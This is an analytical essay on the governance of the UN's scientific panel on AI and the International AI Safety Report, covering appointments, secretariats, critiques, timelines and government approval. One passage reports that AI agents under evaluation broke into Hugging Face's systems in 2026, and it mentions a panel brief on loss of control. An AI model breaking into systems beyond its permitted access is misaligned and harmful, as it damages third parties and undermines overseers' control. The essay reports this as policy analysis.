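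The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis. Governments agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The resolution asks for a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel may also write short briefs on subjects of its choice and update the Assembly up to twice a year, but it may not prescribe policy.

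An open call for the UN's scientific panel on AI in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 of the applicants after considering their expertise, region and gender, along with nominations from governments. No country could have more than two members, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that the United States and China each got two. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests.

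There was no longer a consensus when the Assembly voted on the appointments in February 2026. It approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (Euronews, 2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The other 72 member states cast no recorded vote, so the result is better evidence of how isolated the American position was than of how many governments care about the panel.

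All 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have the same three-year term, which Minkara dates from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs at their first meeting, in March. They first met in person in Madrid in April.

Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to serve as the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had represented 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI. As a compromise, the digital office coordinates a secretariat that includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The secretariat provides logistical and other support but does not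 direct the science, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

The panel's FAQ describes this staffing but gives no budget. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for shrinking donor funds, sometimes by lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates. A secretariat made up of such agencies could suffer from both the shortage of money and the rivalry.

### The first report and the Global Dialogue

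The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where every UN member can discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The panel presents its report there, but the Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes the plans for the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next is due in New York in 2027, when governments will also review the Global Digital Compact.

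This link gives the panel a deadline that nobody has to negotiate, much like the fixed reviews under the Montreal Protocol. The panel met it by publishing a shorter report. Its FAQ had announced an "inaugural annual report" for July, but on 1 July the panel published a preliminary report and said that the first comprehensive one would follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). This was a sensible choice, because the members had been in office for less than five months.

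The preliminary report soon drew criticism from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), who argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The question is fair because the founding resolution did not say how the panel should set its rules of procedure, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work them out. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

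Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the report's definition of AI. The definition builds on earlier ones by the OECD and the EU, but in Salvaggio's reading it leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which makes it harder to hold them responsible. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the report itself traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", so the problem is more inconsistency than omission. Still, the complaint shows that 40 experts can make a political choice while trying to be neutral, even with no government present.

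### The same shocks for both bodies

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Bletchley Park agreement and a British commission | General Assembly resolution |
| Who picks the authors | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes, the Assembly appoints |
| Last word on the text | The chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Secretariat | British institute and Mila | UN digital office, with other UN agencies |
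| Known end date | None for the secretariat | Members' terms end in February 2029 |
| Output | Five publications, May 2024 to February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, brief in September |

If Bengio left, the Safety Report would lose the person who chooses its writers and settles its disputes. The 2024 rules don't provide for a deputy or a way to pick a successor. Britain could appoint a successor quickly, and the lead writers and secretariat know how to produce an edition, but governments that trust Bengio might not trust a new British choice as readily. The UN panel would still have Ressa as co-chair, and its members could elect another. The panel faces a more serious problem in February 2029, when all its members' terms end on the same day. Unless the Assembly reappoints some of them, the panel will lose all its experience.

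The two bodies are also poor backups for each other because they share people. Besides Bengio, the computer scientist Teresa Ludermir is a senior adviser to the report and a member of the panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the report's advisory panel in July 2025. The overlap makes it easier to divide the work, but one resignation could weaken both bodies.

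Losing Britain's support would damage the report more than losing any other government's. A British government institute employs nearly two-thirds of the secretariat and also coordinates the network of testing institutes. If Britain withdrew, Mila's five staff might keep the files and contacts together while somebody looked for money. The UN panel has no comparable lead government, and only the General Assembly can close it, but it depends on the Secretary-General's office. Guterres leaves at the end of 2026, and his successor may have other priorities or replace Gill.

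Both bodies have already been through the third shock, an objection from a major AI power. American scientists stayed involved when their government did not, as they had at the IPCC. Nine of the 2026 report's writers worked at American universities, and American companies reviewed the drafts, although the US government had withdrawn its support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists an American member, Martha Palmer, and a Chinese member, Jian Wang.

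A government that objects could still harm both bodies indirectly, by stopping its own institute from publishing or discouraging companies from sharing data. The restrictions on the American testing centre's reports since June 2026 may matter more to the next assessment than the American vote in the Assembly did.

China has so far supported both bodies, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also describes Chinese plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization. If that organization began to publish assessments, governments might choose between rival accounts of the science.

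### Can either keep up with the field?

The 2026 edition gives one measure of how fast an assessment goes out of date. It reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The length of these tasks had therefore at least tripled in a year. If it kept growing at exactly that rate, then after t years:

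length of task = length at the time of the report × 3^t

If the trend continued at a tripling each year, the figure in the report would be too low by a factor of about 1.3 after three months, 3 after a year, and 1,260 after six and a half years, a typical cycle at the IPCC. The last number is not a forecast, since no trend is certain to hold for that long, but it shows why nobody proposes to copy the IPCC's timetable for AI.

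The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. The Safety Report has a section on loss of control, but its February edition came out before the breach.

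The brief also shows the drawbacks of speed. The panel issued it as an unedited advance version, and Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. The brief also blurred the division of labour between the two bodies. The Safety Report had narrowed its scope to leave broader subjects to the UN panel, but the panel then chose one of the report's central subjects for its first brief.

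The Safety Report can cover a major event within a few months through its updates, and the UN panel can do the same through its briefs. The Safety Report has the longer record, including two updates within two months. Neither could help a government that has a week to decide how to respond to a new model. Such a government would need direct access to the model, as well as test results from an institute.

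### Should AI have a climate-style panel?

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that supporters and critics alike were calling the UN panel an "IPCC for AI" within weeks of its creation. The nickname is misleading, because no body of member governments approves the panel's outlines or summaries. Negotiators had argued about how much of a role governments should have. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it.

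Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, made a detailed case for a government role while the talks were under way, aiming to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. Their submission to the UN, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed a council of 40 member states above a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, with four working groups on particular subjects. The council could review the report and add footnotes, so governments would have had a formal way to state disagreement without approving the report line by line.

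One reason to give governments a role, according to Oweke, is that scientists who work in complete isolation from them may produce findings that are irrelevant to policymakers. A minister from a country with few AI specialists has little reason to act on a report if other people chose its questions.

The argument against government involvement is that too much of it can weaken a panel's scientific credibility and slow its work. Oweke attributes the length of the IPCC's cycles to its many layers of review and approval. AI is at least as contested among the major powers as climate change, and evidence about it goes out of date much faster, so a government could protect its companies just by asking for more time.

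The record of the two AI bodies supports the critics most clearly on vetoes. The United States opposed the UN panel's membership and was outvoted. Had the UN panel followed the IPCC's practice of consensus, a single determined government could have kept it from starting work. The Safety Report likewise came out on time without American support. But the need for consensus did weaken the UN panel's founding resolution, which governments left vague because they could not agree on the panel's working principles.

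The evidence that government approval slows reports is more mixed. The two AI bodies have published seven documents since May 2024, while the IPCC has failed to agree on a timetable. But some of the difference is because the AI documents are shorter and go through far less review. Governments also approve the summaries of IPBES, the UN-backed biodiversity panel, whose cycles take about three years according to Oweke. Approval therefore doesn't have to mean a seven-year wait, although three years would still be too long for AI.

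Events in New Delhi are some evidence for the supporters' point about ownership. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that praised model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Later that month, India's own summit produced a declaration that mentioned neither risk nor thresholds. Nearly all the governments with a nominee on the report's advisory panel endorsed the declaration, and they could do so without embarrassment because they had never approved the report's findings.

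Even if governments had approved the Safety Report, that might not have changed the declaration. Four governments refused to welcome the IPCC's 2018 report two months after approving it. The United States did not continue to back the Safety Report despite having nominated an expert, though commenting on a draft gives a government much less ownership of a report than approving it does. Governments might also have approved the report only after deleting the passages on thresholds, which would have left the public with a less frank report and still no strong declaration.

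Footnotes like those Morse and colleagues proposed would avoid most of these dangers if governments had to submit them by a fixed date. The Safety Report's 2024 rules already allowed something similar for its nominees. The UN panel could ask governments for signed comments on its 2027 report and print the disagreements without waiting for consent. A government that disputed the evidence would then have to explain why in public, and one that raised no objection would find it harder to dismiss the findings at the Dialogue in New York.
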